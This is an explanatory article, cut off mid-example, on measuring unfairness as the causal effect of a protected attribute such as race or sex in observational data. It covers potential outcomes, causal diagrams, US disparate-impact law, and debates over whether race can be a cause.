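# Measuring Unfairness as the Causal Effect of a Protected Attribute in Observational Data

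## What does it mean to measure unfairness as a causal effect?

Causal measurement of unfairness uses methods from statistics and machine learning to estimate how much a protected attribute changes what happens to people. A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, for which law or ethics forbids certain differences in treatment. The outcome may be a job offer, a salary, a police stop or a score from a computer model. Most of the data are observational, meaning they come from ordinary records of who applied and who got what, not from experiments.

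The simplest summary of such records is the raw gap, the difference in average outcome between two groups with nothing adjusted for. Write A = 1 for members of the protected group, A = 0 for everyone else, and Y for the outcome. The raw gap is then

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0],

where E[Y | A = 1] stands for the average of Y among people with A = 1. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, is the requirement that this gap be zero. Anyone can compute it, and it needs no theory of how the records came about. But groups can differ in outcome for many reasons, and only some of those reasons run through the attribute. Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore replace the question of whether a decision is discriminatory with the question of whether the protected attribute has a causal effect on it.

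### Potential outcomes

A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Jerzy Neyman introduced a notation for this comparison in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended it to observational studies. In their scheme, every person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), which are the outcomes that person would have as a member of the protected group and outside it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average causal effect is the mean of this difference over the population.

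The records contain only one of a person's two potential outcomes. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, use the example of a woman whom an employer rejects. With A = 1 for female and Y = 1 for a job offer, her Y(1) is 0, and the employer's files contain it. They don't contain her Y(0), the decision she would have received as a man. The effect on her is 0 if the employer would have rejected her as a man too and −1 if he would have hired her, but her record is the same in both cases. Statisticians call this inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it is why most work in the field estimates average effects.

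Averaging alone does not solve this problem, because the raw gap compares Y(1) values from one set of people with Y(0) values from another, and the two sets may differ in ways that matter to the outcome. In a randomised trial, treatment is assigned at random, so the two sets are alike on average and the raw gap estimates the effect. Researchers cannot randomly assign race or sex (and whether race can be a cause at all is disputed separately). The analyst must therefore argue that the outcomes of certain people outside the protected group can stand in for the missing outcomes of people inside it. Choosing those people requires some account of how the data arose.

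### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram is such an account in graphical form. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from A to Y if A may help to determine Y. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) starts from a structural causal model, which is a list of equations, one per variable. Each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and from background factors outside the model. To obtain Y(1), one replaces the equation for A with A = 1, leaves the other equations alone and solves for Y. Potential outcomes and diagrams are thus two ways of writing the same thing, and Makhlouf and colleagues treat the two frameworks as formally equivalent.

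An analyst who draws an arrow assumes very little, since the influence along it may turn out to be zero. Leaving an arrow out is a strong assumption because it means there is no such influence.

How an analyst should treat another variable depends on its place in the diagram. A confounder contributes to a non-causal association between the attribute and the outcome, and the attribute does not affect it. In textbook cases the confounder causes both. That description fits race poorly, since age does not cause race, and Plečko and Bareinboim allow for a looser link in which some unrecorded factor influences both the attribute and the confounder. One of their examples is COMPAS, a risk score used in the courts of Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. The software classed non-white people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people.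 Plečko and Bareinboim treat age and gender as confounders here. The racial groups may differ in age, and age may affect the prediction, but race does not determine age.

A mediator is a variable that the attribute affects and that in turn affects the outcome. In the COMPAS diagram, the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. A better-known example is admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Makhlouf and colleagues recount that the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants, yet the rates within departments were about the same. Women applied more often to departments that admitted few people, so choice of department lies on a path from gender to admission. Comparing men with women within each department excludes that path and leaves the direct effect, the part that does not pass through the listed mediators,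 which can be near zero even when the total effect is large.

A collider is a variable that two others both affect, and conditioning on it can create an association between them. Suppose half the applicants in each group are skilled, and an employer hires every skilled applicant but takes unskilled ones only from outside the protected group. Skill and group are unrelated among applicants, but among employees, every protected worker is skilled and some of the others are not. Employment is the collider, and an analyst who has only payroll data has already conditioned on it. If skill raised pay and average pay were equal between the two groups of employees, protected workers would be earning less than equally skilled workers outside the group.

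### A constructed hiring example

The counts in this table are invented. One thousand people apply to an employer, and each was born in one of two regions, North or South. Group membership does not affect birth region, but the two are correlated in the records because the groups have different histories.

| Birth region | Group | Applicants | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Protected | 400 | 120 | 30% |
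| North | Others | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| South | Protected | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| South | Others | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Both | Protected | 500 | 170 | 34% |
| Both | Others | 500 | 320 | 64% |

The raw gap is 0.34 − 0.64 = −0.30. By the standard of demographic parity the employer fails badly.

Within regions the gaps are smaller: −0.10 in the North and −0.20 in the South. Now assume that region is the only confounder. Among northerners, the hiring rate of the others (40%) then shows what would have happened on average to protected northerners had they not belonged to the protected group, and the same holds for the 70% in the South. Each region supplies half of all applicants, so the average causal effect is

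0.5 × (−0.10) + 0.5 × (−0.20) = −0.15.

In terms of potential outcomes, the employer would hire 40% of the applicants if all of them belonged to the protected group and 55% if none did. Weighting the individual records gives the same result.

Half of the raw gap, then, comes from region rather than from an effect of group membership. Of the protected applicants, 80% come from the North, compared with 20% of the others, and the employer hires northerners from either group at a lower rate. The employer may still be at fault, because there may be no good reason to prefer southerners, and the preference harms the protected group more. But that is a different complaint from saying that the employer treats people differently because of their group, and it calls for a different remedy. Treating the groups equally within each region would remove the −0.15, but a raw gap would remain.

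The −0.15 depends on the assumption about region. If the groups also differed in schooling for reasons unconnected with group membership, and schooling mattered to the employer, the −0.15 would be off by an amount we could not calculate from these counts.

### Why the joint distribution is not enough

The joint distribution of some variables is the list of how often each combination of their values occurs. In the hiring example, it has eight shares, one for each combination of region, group and hiring decision. Demographic parity depends only on this list. Other common fairness criteria also depend only on a joint distribution, but they need records of one more variable. Equal opportunity, for instance, requires the true positive rate, the share of truly qualified people whom a model approves, to be the same in every group.

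The same eight counts could also have a different causal explanation. Suppose "region" now means where applicants live when they apply, and group membership affects it because southern landlords turn protected tenants away. Suppose also that there are no confounders. Region is then a mediator, and the entire −0.30 is an effect of group membership. If the protected applicants had not belonged to the group, they would have lived in the South as often as the others do, and the employer would have hired 64% of them. The effect is therefore −0.15 if region is a birthplace and −0.30 if it is a residence that landlords control. Any criterion that depends only on the joint distribution gives the same result in both cases, because the eight counts are the same. More records would make the estimates of the eight shares more precise but would not help to choose between the two explanations.

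Plečko and Bareinboim make this point more generally using the causal hierarchy theorem, an earlier result of Bareinboim and others. According to the theorem, one can almost never recover the distribution of counterfactual outcomes from the observed distribution alone. Doing so requires something from outside the data, such as knowledge of how landlords behave or of when a variable took its value.

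The raw gap is weaker still, since it compresses the joint distribution into one number. Plečko and Bareinboim show how much this loses with a simple model of the Berkeley case, in which they put the gap at 14 points. Let α be the direct effect of gender on the chance of admission, λ the effect of gender on applying to a science department, and β the effect of applying to science on admission. In their model the raw gap works out as

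α + λβ.

A university that ignores gender, with α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, has a gap of 0.14. So does a university that ignores department and favours men, with α = 0.14 and β = 0. A court that knew only the gap could not tell the two universities apart. Department records would distinguish them, because men and women in the same department would have equal admission rates at the first university and rates 14 points apart at the second. The example is therefore an argument against the raw gap, but not by itself against every criterion that uses the joint distribution. An argument against all of those criteria requires a case like the two regions, where all the counts agree.

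Plečko and Bareinboim turn the Berkeley point into a formal requirement. A measure of direct discrimination should at least be zero whenever the attribute does not enter the decision, and measures of indirect and spurious discrimination should likewise be zero when those kinds of discrimination are absent. The raw gap does not meet this requirement for any of the three because it mixes the three kinds of variation.

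The error can also run the other way, with equal rates hiding an effect. Makhlouf and colleagues construct an automated system that decides which teachers to fire, and ask whether it penalises teachers whose classes start the year at a low level. Half the schools are in rich neighbourhoods and half in poor ones. In rich neighbourhoods 80% of classes start at a high level, and in poor ones 80% start at a low level. The firing rates are:

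| Neighbourhood | Low-level class | High-level class |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 25% | 6.75% |
| Poor | 1% | 2% |

The system fires 5.8% of teachers with low-level classes and 5.8% of teachers with high-level classes, so demographic parity holds. But neighbourhood is a confounder. If every teacher had a low-level class, the system would fire 13% of them, and if every teacher had a high-level class, it would fire about 4.4%. The harm falls on teachers with low-level classes in rich neighbourhoods, who are too few to affect the overall rate noticeably.

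Khademi and colleagues attribute many known problems with fairness criteria, including that some of them cannot be satisfied together, to the criteria's reliance on the joint distribution. Switching to causal criteria may solve less than this suggests. Makhlouf and colleagues count nineteen causal notions of fairness, so an analyst who takes a causal approach still has to choose among definitions, and also has to make assumptions that demographic parity doesn't require.

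### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law has two theories of discrimination, and causation plays a different part in each. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against an individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's legal advisers, interprets those words as but-for causation, meaning that the decision would have been different without the trait. This is a claim about a potential outcome. The opinion also interprets Title VII as concerned with motive, which has no obvious place in a causal diagram.

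A rule has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but falls more harshly on one group. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), where an employer required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements had a disparate impact on black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court ruled against the requirements even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Under the statute as Congress amended it in 1991, the plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

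In the first step of a disparate-impact claim, the cause is a practice, whereas in a disparate-treatment claim it is the person's trait. A raw gap between groups is not enough to prove either. In Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989), the Supreme Court refused to infer disparate impact from the racial make-up of a salmon cannery's workforce alone and required plaintiffs to identify the practice responsible.

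Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to the direct path from attribute to outcome, and disparate impact to the direct, indirect and spurious paths together. So under their definitions, the constructed employer's preference for southerners falls under disparate impact, even though the part of the gap it produces is not an effect of group membership. The −0.15 difference within regions could support a claim of disparate treatment only if it does not run through a legitimate mediator such as qualifications.

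In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent. The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a means of detecting intentional discrimination. According to the Justice Department's summary, plaintiffs must prove that the specific hiring practice caused the unequal outcomes and must offer a workable alternative. The opinion does not amend Title VII, and private and state-law claims can still be brought, as the National Law Review noted in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised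 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In October 2026, in a school admissions case from Maryland, the Supreme Court took up the related question of whether a group that says a race-neutral policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*).

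## Can race or sex be a cause?

In the examples so far, each person had two potential outcomes, one inside the protected group and one outside it. This pair is easy to accept when the cause is a training course, because the same applicant could have taken the course or skipped it. It is harder to say what would have happened to a particular woman had she been a man. Holland (1986) denied in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that traits like sex can be causes.

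### Holland's argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. The effect of a cause on a person is the difference between that person's potential outcomes under the cause and under some alternative.
2. Both outcomes exist only if either cause could have acted on that person. Whether anyone could arrange this in practice doesn't matter.
3. Race and sex are attributes, and a person's attributes could not have been different.
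4. So race and sex have no effects in this sense.

On Holland's view, the effect of race is undefined rather than zero, because even a zero effect requires both outcomes to exist. An employer's files on a rejected woman don't include the decision she would have received as a man, and Holland holds that no such decision exists. His own example is a student's test score, which schooling can affect but the student's race or gender cannot. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, quotes the statistician David Cox making a similar point, that in most situations gender is an intrinsic property of a person and so not a causal variable.

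In *Causation and Race*, Holland (2003) argues that race still has a place in causal studies. He thinks it is a mistake to interpret the "race effect" in a regression as causal, but says a researcher can change something else, such as the make-up of a test, and see whether the change affects black and white test-takers differently. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) repeats this advice. This approach does not address whether an employer treated someone worse because of their race, which is the question most people bring to hiring records.

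### Replies that find something else to manipulate

Greiner and Rubin (2011) accept that causes must be manipulable, so they define the treatment as the decision-maker's perception of the attribute. An employer's impression of an applicant's race can be changed even if the race itself cannot. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) had already run the best-known experiment of this kind. They randomly assigned black- and white-sounding names to résumés and sent the résumés to employers, which let them compare responses without changing anyone's race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the white-sounding names brought 50% more callbacks.

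Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the idea to recorded decisions and stress that the analyst must specify when the perception occurs. If the cause is a person's sex from conception onwards, almost everything in the file comes after it, but if the cause is the impression an employer forms on opening the résumé, schooling comes before it and the interview score after it. Suppose biased interviewers mark women down and the firm then hires strictly by score. An analyst who compares men and women with equal scores will find no effect of gender, because the discrimination is already in the scores. Choosing a later moment puts more variables before the treatment, which makes it easier to argue that the people compared are alike, but the estimate then leaves out any discrimination before that moment.

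Sen and Wasow (2016) instead describe race as a bundle of sticks, meaning a composite of traits, some of which a researcher could in theory change. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, do something similar for exam questions. One mathematics question in the American college admissions test of the 1980s was about basketball, and about 27% more boys than girls answered it correctly. Suk and Lyu would ask how a girl would have done with the exposure to sport typical of boys, which a school could give her, rather than how she would have done as a boy. But their model treats the component (exposure to sport) and the group (sex) as coinciding in the observed data, so records of sex and answers alone cannot show that sport, rather than some other difference between boys and girls, produced the gap.

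VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) keep the regression but reinterpret the coefficient on race, which is the difference in outcome between racial groups among people who have the same values of the other variables. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, summarise the proposal: one can read such an estimate as the result of an intervention on other, manipulable variables, given certain assumptions about them. If the other variable is family income, for example, the coefficient can represent the racial gap that would remain if incomes were equalised. This interpretation does not depend on whether race is a cause, but it does require that income be a cause and that no unrecorded variable confound its effect.

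### Rejecting the first premise

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, sees no reason to restrict causes to things people can manipulate. A structural causal model determines what would follow from setting a variable to some value, whether or not anyone could make the change. By this standard the moon's gravity causes the tides, although no one can adjust the moon. Glymour and Glymour titled their 2014 commentary *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Madras and colleagues also consider the effect of an immutable attribute a valid notion, and cite an older argument by Marini and Singer that causes include a thing's internal attributes as well as what happens to it from outside.

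Imbens finds this unsatisfactory, and his objection applies as much to obesity as to race. Diet, exercise and surgery can all make an obese person thinner, and they may have different effects on mortality. Pearl agrees but holds that setting obesity to a value is still a well-defined "virtual" intervention that leaves everything else intact. Imbens replies that he does not know what such an intervention would be or why a policymaker should care about it. A practical problem is that whether diet is a confounder or a mediator depends on which intervention one has in mind. Imbens has the same trouble with the sentence "she did not get the position because she is a woman", which he thinks becomes clear only when someone names an intervention, such as hiding the candidate's sex from those who decide. Orchestras have done this by holding auditions behind a curtain.

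Imbens seems right that naming an intervention makes a causal claim easier to check, but this does not show that the claim was meaningless before. Woodward (2026) takes roughly this middle position in *Race as a Cause*. He holds that when a property cannot be manipulated, causal claims about it are often unclear, and he suggests that more precise claims can often replace them.

### The constructivist objection

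Holland's critics mostly assume that a researcher can vary race, or the perception of it, while keeping a person's other traits the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) dispute this in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, arguing that race consists partly of the neighbourhoods, names, schooling and police records that go with it in a given society. Philosophers call this view thick constructivism, while the thin version holds that only ancestry and appearance make up a person's race. If the thick view is correct, a researcher who holds neighbourhood and schooling fixed has held part of race fixed, and the remaining difference is not an effect of race.

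Mossé and colleagues restate the objection as a problem about modularity, the requirement that one can intervene on each variable in a causal model separately. An object's colour and its exact shade violate this requirement, because nobody can turn a crimson object blue and leave it crimson. If a name is part of what makes someone black, then race and name are related in the same way, and it is unclear what it would mean to change race alone in a model that contains both.

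This objection differs from Holland's, and it would hold even if race were easy to change. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers*, warns against confusing the practical difficulty of manipulating race with the theoretical question of whether race can be isolated. The objection also applies to Greiner and Rubin, since a reader who takes an applicant to be black may interpret the same school and home town differently.

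Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the example of a prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges, and *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) uses it too. The prosecutor's file lists the arrested person's race, the neighbourhood of the arrest and the prior record. A researcher who changes only the race must put both arrestees in the same place, say Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor expects an arrestee there to be black, so the white arrestee seems unusual. A white arrestee would more typically come from somewhere like the Upper East Side of Manhattan. Holding the prior record fixed raises the same problem, because heavier policing in places like Brownsville gives residents longer records.

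The definition of race can change the conclusion, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, prior records aside, prosecutors charge 70% of people arrested in Brownsville and 40% of people arrested on the Upper East Side, regardless of race. Suppose also that 90% of black arrestees and 20% of white arrestees come from Brownsville, and the rest from the Upper East Side. Changing the race on a file but not the neighbourhood has no effect on the decision, yet prosecutors charge 67% of black arrestees and 46% of white ones. Someone who thinks of race as ancestry alone will say that these prosecutors do not discriminate by race and that the neighbourhood rule is a separate problem. For a thick constructivist, arrest in Brownsville is part of being black in New York, so the lack of an effect is weak evidence about how prosecutors treat black people.

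The thick view has a difficulty too, because it seems to imply that people can change race by moving house or choosing a university. Mossé and colleagues reply on the constructivist's behalf that a trait can be part of what makes up race even if changing that trait isn't enough to change a person's race. Kohler-Hausmann drew the radical conclusion, quoted by Leavitt, that "racial discrimination cannot be defined as the treatment effect of race."

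### Leavitt's family of effects

Leavitt argues that both camps share an unnecessary premise, that estimating a causal effect of race requires holding everything else equal. Working from that premise, Sen and Wasow study one trait at a time, while Kohler-Hausmann abandons the causal framework.

His starting point is the decision-maker. Let yᵢ(a, v) be the response of prosecutor i to a file that gives race a (1 for black, 0 for white) and other traits v, here neighbourhood and prior record. An effect of race on this prosecutor is any difference

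yᵢ(1, v) − yᵢ(0, v′).

The definition of a potential outcome allows v and v′ to differ. All the terms exist because, on Leavitt's account, descent determines who counts as black or white. Either race can therefore occur with any neighbourhood and record, though some combinations, such as a white arrestee in Brownsville, are unusual.

To get a single number, one averages over prosecutors and over traits. Write ȳ(a, v) for the average response of all prosecutors to a file with race a and traits v. At one end of the family is the all-else-equal effect, which gives every combination of traits the same weight ρ(v) for both races:

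Σ ρ(v) [ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v)].

At the other end is the within-race effect, which weights traits by how common they are in each group, q₁(v) for black people and q₀(v) for white people:

Σ q₁(v) ȳ(1, v) − Σ q₀(v) ȳ(0, v).

For the invented prosecutors, the all-else-equal effect is 0 for any choice of weights, and the within-race effect is 0.67 − 0.46 = 0.21. Mixed effects fall between these two definitions, holding some traits fixed and letting others vary. In a study of police force, a researcher might hold fixed whether a civilian carried a weapon, since that can justify force, and let dress and neighbourhood differ by race as they actually do. Health care researchers already take this approach. McGuire and colleagues (2006) hold patients' health status equal across races and leave differences in socioeconomic status in place, because only medical need should determine treatment.

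Leavitt argues that the choice among these effects is separate from the credibility of the estimate. "Confounding" can mean the failure of either of two conditions. The first is that every decision-maker has the same chances of receiving each kind of file. If prosecutors in heavily policed boroughs received more black files and also charged more readily, the comparison would mix the effect of race with differences between prosecutors. The second is that race is unrelated to neighbourhood and record across the files. Experimenters usually impose both, but an unbiased estimate requires only the first, provided that every kind of file with a positive weight has some chance of turning up. The second matters only if the researcher takes the weights from the design, in which case it selects the all-else-equal effect.

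This refutes Kohler-Hausmann's conclusion as a point of logic, since a contrast between a typical black file and a typical white file is an ordinary causal effect on the prosecutor. It is less clear that this effect should be called an "effect of race", because the invented prosecutors never look at race, yet their within-race effect is 21 points. Leavitt accepts that anyone who reports such a number is making a claim about what the racial category is.

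### The campaign experiment

Leavitt applies the framework to an experiment by Zárate and colleagues (2024) on whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. A national sample of Hispanic adults each heard a recorded speech by a fictional state representative seeking re-election. A written introduction called him either Josh Martin, who is White, or Josué Martínez, who is Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. One actor made all the recordings, which were the same for both candidates. Respondents then rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined vote intention, trust, liking and feeling represented.

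For realistic weights, Leavitt used the Spanish-language advertisements of candidates for the US House of Representatives from 2010 to 2018. There were 49 Anglo and 77 Hispanic candidates who ran such advertisements. The main comparison covers only the two Spanish versions of the speech:

| Candidate | Rating, American accent | Rating, native accent | Real candidates with American accent | Real candidates with native accent |
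|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 | 96% | 4% |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 | 17% | 83% |

The all-else-equal effect gives both candidates the same mix of accents, 48% American and 52% native, and comes to −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.03. The within-race effect gives each candidate the accents of his own group:

(0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62) − (0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63) ≈ 0.10,

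with an interval from 0.04 to 0.15. So the same ratings show a preference for the Hispanic candidate under one definition and none under the other.

The table also shows that the 0.10 comes from accent. Respondents liked a native accent in Spanish equally well in either candidate, but real Hispanic candidates have one far more often. Leavitt concludes that voters reward the candidate who is Hispanic in the way Hispanic candidates usually are. A sceptic could say that voters reward good Spanish. The experiment can't distinguish between these interpretations because both fit every number in the table.

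The estimate of roughly zero also depends on the choice to leave out the English speech, where the Hispanic name and label raised the candidate's ratings. Leavitt estimates that they increased the share of respondents who saw him as Hispanic by 86 percentage points, and that seeing him as Hispanic raised ratings by 0.14 (interval 0.08 to 0.20) among those whose perception the label changed. Multiplying the two gives a label effect of about 0.12. Weighting all three speeches equally would then give an all-else-equal effect of about 0.04 instead of roughly zero.

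The 0.14 comes from what Leavitt calls the perception-based approach, in which the researcher controls only a cue such as a name. He divides the cue's average effect on ratings by its average effect on perceived race. This gives the effect among people whose perception of race the cue would change, as long as the cue never shifts anyone's perception of race in the opposite direction and never changes other impressions in people whose perception of race stays the same. The researcher no longer chooses which other traits change along with perceived race. In separate ratings of first names, people judged "Josué" much more foreign than white-sounding names and somewhat more working-class, so the 0.14 probably includes some reaction to foreignness. Accent also affected perceived race, with 35% of respondents taking the Anglo candidate to be Hispanic when the speech had native-accented Spanish,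 compared with 8% when it was in English. The estimated effect of perceived race was indistinguishable from zero in both Spanish versions.

### Race as a higher-level variable

Mossé and colleagues answer the modularity problem by putting race and its parts in separate models. One model contains detailed traits such as name, ancestry, appearance and schooling, and a second contains race. A mapping they call an alignment specifies which combinations of traits amount to which race. Nobody can change race without changing some of the traits, but this doesn't violate modularity because race and the traits never appear in the same model.

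The mapping is useful only if it is causally consistent, meaning that different ways of making the same high-level change have the same effect. Mossé and colleagues give the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Replacing crimson with cyan or scarlet with turquoise stops the pecking equally well, so one can say that red causes it. For a résumé, consistency requires that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" affect callbacks about as much as other changes that would alter the applicant's likely race. Changing Harvard to Howard, a historically black university, might well have a different effect. They allow for approximate consistency and regard it as largely an empirical question whether race meets even that standard.

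The campaign experiment suggests that it can fail. In the Spanish speeches, changing the name and label barely affected ratings, while changing the accent shifted them by 0.13 or 0.14. If both are parts of being Hispanic, being Hispanic has no single effect on these voters until someone decides how to combine the two.

Even if consistency held, researchers would still have to choose which people to compare. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employer fired a man for being gay. The Supreme Court majority found sex discrimination because a woman attracted to men would have kept the job. The dissenters instead held same-sex attraction fixed and pointed out that the employer would have fired a lesbian too. Mossé and colleagues conclude that the choice between such comparisons is partly normative. In their framework, a researcher can hold a trait fixed because the comparison matters morally,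 without claiming that the trait is not part of sex or race.

They also separate two causal questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether a person would have fared better if they were of a different race, given what race now is. The other is whether the person would have fared better if society had constructed race differently, for instance without linking it to certain neighbourhoods. Hiring records provide only weak evidence on the second question, since they all come from a society in which that link exists.

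### What the positions imply for someone with only records

The thousand hiring records of the earlier example, from an employer who preferred southerners, make the differences concrete. Someone who holds these records and nothing else would report different figures under different views:

| View | Figure | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Holland | −0.30 | A difference between groups, not an effect |
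| Greiner and Rubin | −0.15 | The effect of the employer's perception of group membership |
| Sen and Wasow | +0.20 and +0.30 | The effect of coming from the South, within the protected group and among the others |
| VanderWeele and Robinson | −0.15 | The gap that would remain if half of each group came from the North |
| Pearl | −0.15 or −0.30 | The total effect of membership, if region is a birthplace or if landlords control it |
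| Leavitt | −0.15 and −0.30 | The all-else-equal effect and the within-race effect |

Every causal reading needs assumptions that the counts cannot support. Greiner and Rubin's reading assumes that the employer perceived the group membership shown in the records, and that the records contain everything else he saw that differed between the groups and mattered to him. How an applicant's region was determined doesn't matter on this reading, because it is already settled when the employer reads the application. The effect is −0.15 whether region was determined by birth or by a landlord, and it covers only what this employer did. Pearl's reading also includes what the landlords did, which is why it needs a causal diagram and a decision about direct effects. A thick constructivist who thinks region is part of group membership would not call the −0.15 an effect of membership at all.

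In Leavitt's framework, the within-race effect equals the raw gap if the weights are the actual frequencies in each group and cases reach decision-makers as if at random. The raw gap, which earlier looked like only a difference between groups, is then a causal effect on the decision-maker of meeting a typical member of one group instead of the other. It can be large even for an employer who ignores group membership entirely. The assumption of random assignment may not hold in observational records. Court files may come disproportionately from harsh prosecutors, and police files leave out everyone whom officers chose not to stop. Leavitt's own estimates come from a randomised experiment, and he leaves the extension to observational studies as an open task.

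The all-else-equal effect is often harder to estimate from records, because it requires people from both groups at every combination of traits that receives weight. If no white person was ever arrested in Brownsville, we cannot learn from the files how prosecutors would have treated one. Partly for such reasons, Tolbert (2024), in *Causal agnosticism about race*, recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, since the conditions for inferring causation often fail for race. Estimating the within-race effect requires only the kinds of files that arrestees of each race actually have, and ordinary records contain these.

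## Whose effect must be zero: everyone's, one group's or each person's?

However an analyst defines the effect of a protected attribute, its size will usually vary from person to person. A standard that requires the effect to be zero must therefore specify whose effect it means. Khademi and colleagues define two standards, both of them averages. A decision rule is fair on average causal effect (FACE) if

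E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 0,

where the average covers the whole population. It is fair on average causal effect on the treated (FACT) if

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] = 0,

where the average covers the protected group only. "Treated" is a term from medical trials and here means the members of that group.

### Averages over different people

In the invented hiring records, with birth region as the only confounder, membership of the protected group lowers an applicant's chance of a job by 10 points in the North and by 20 points in the South. Every average effect is a mixture of these two numbers:

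| Average over | From the North | From the South | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | −0.15 |
| Protected group | 80% | 20% | −0.12 |
| Others | 20% | 80% | −0.18 |

The protected group has the smallest average effect because most of its members come from the North, where membership matters less. The employer hired 170 of the 500 protected applicants and would have hired 230 had they been outside the group, so they lost 60 jobs because of the effect, an average of −0.12. The −0.18 for the other 500 applicants is hypothetical, since the employer hired 320 of them and would have hired 230 had they belonged to the protected group. The average over everyone combines the 60 lost jobs with these 90 hypothetical ones, so someone working out compensation would want the −0.12.

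A rule can also meet one standard and fail the other. If membership lowered the chance of a job by 10 percentage points in the North and raised it by 10 in the South, the average effect could be zero over everyone but −6 percentage points over the protected group. Khademi and colleagues reached different conclusions with FACE and FACT on one set of police records.

### Harm that an average can hide

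Even FACT allows harm to some members of the protected group if other members gain as much. Suppose two managers share the applications. One lowers protected applicants' chances by 0.2 and the other raises them by 0.2, and each handles half of these applicants. The average effect on the protected group is then

0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, reject purely average standards for this reason. They point out that anyone who defends an average standard by saying that no such balancing occurs in a particular case is already making a claim about individual counterfactuals.

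If the files included the manager's name, an analyst could find the two opposite effects, but not how many individuals membership harms or helps. In the North, the employer would hire 40% of applicants if none belonged to the protected group and 30% if all did. Membership might prevent 10% of northerners from being hired and help nobody, or it might prevent 40% from being hired and get a different 30% hired. Both possibilities fit the two rates, and so does anything in between. By the same reasoning, membership would harm between 20% and 50% of southerners. Of the thousand applicants, then, membership would harm between 150 and 450 and help between 0 and 300, with an average effect of −0.15 in every case. Even an experiment that could assign membership at random would not narrow these ranges, because it would show only one outcome per person.

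Partial identification means reporting the range of values that the data allow instead of a single number. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies this to individual-level fairness, with recidivism scores as its example.

### A standard for each person

Kusner and colleagues propose counterfactual fairness as a standard for individuals. It applies to a predictor Ŷ, which is a rule that someone designs, such as a formula for predicting applicants' grades. Let X be everything in a person's record apart from the protected attribute. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every record (x, a) and every possible prediction y,

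P(Ŷ(1) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(0) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides describe the same person, with her actual record, and differ only in the hypothetical value of the attribute. Comparing a woman with a man who has the same test score is different, since she may have had to be better than him to get that score.

Plečko and Bareinboim have objected that the definition is not fully individual because it requires equal distributions. Silva (2024), who helped write the definition, defends it in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He says that requiring equal distributions differs from requiring equal predictions only in useless cases, for instance when a rule adds separate random noise in the actual and the hypothetical world. The supplement to *Counterfactual Fairness* also gives a stricter version, which requires the two predictions to be equal with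 probability one.

### Computing a counterfactual

Checking this standard requires a structural causal model. Suppose a firm interviews applicants, A = 1 means female, and the interview score M follows

M = 70 − 10A + U.

Interviewers take 10 points off every woman's score. U stands for all other influences on the score, averages zero and has the same distribution among women and men. The firm hires anyone who scores at least 70, so it rejected a woman who scored 65. Finding out what would have happened to her as a man takes three steps.

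1. Abduction: infer her background factors from her record. Since 65 = 70 − 10 + U, her U is 5.
2. Action: set A = 0 and leave U at 5.
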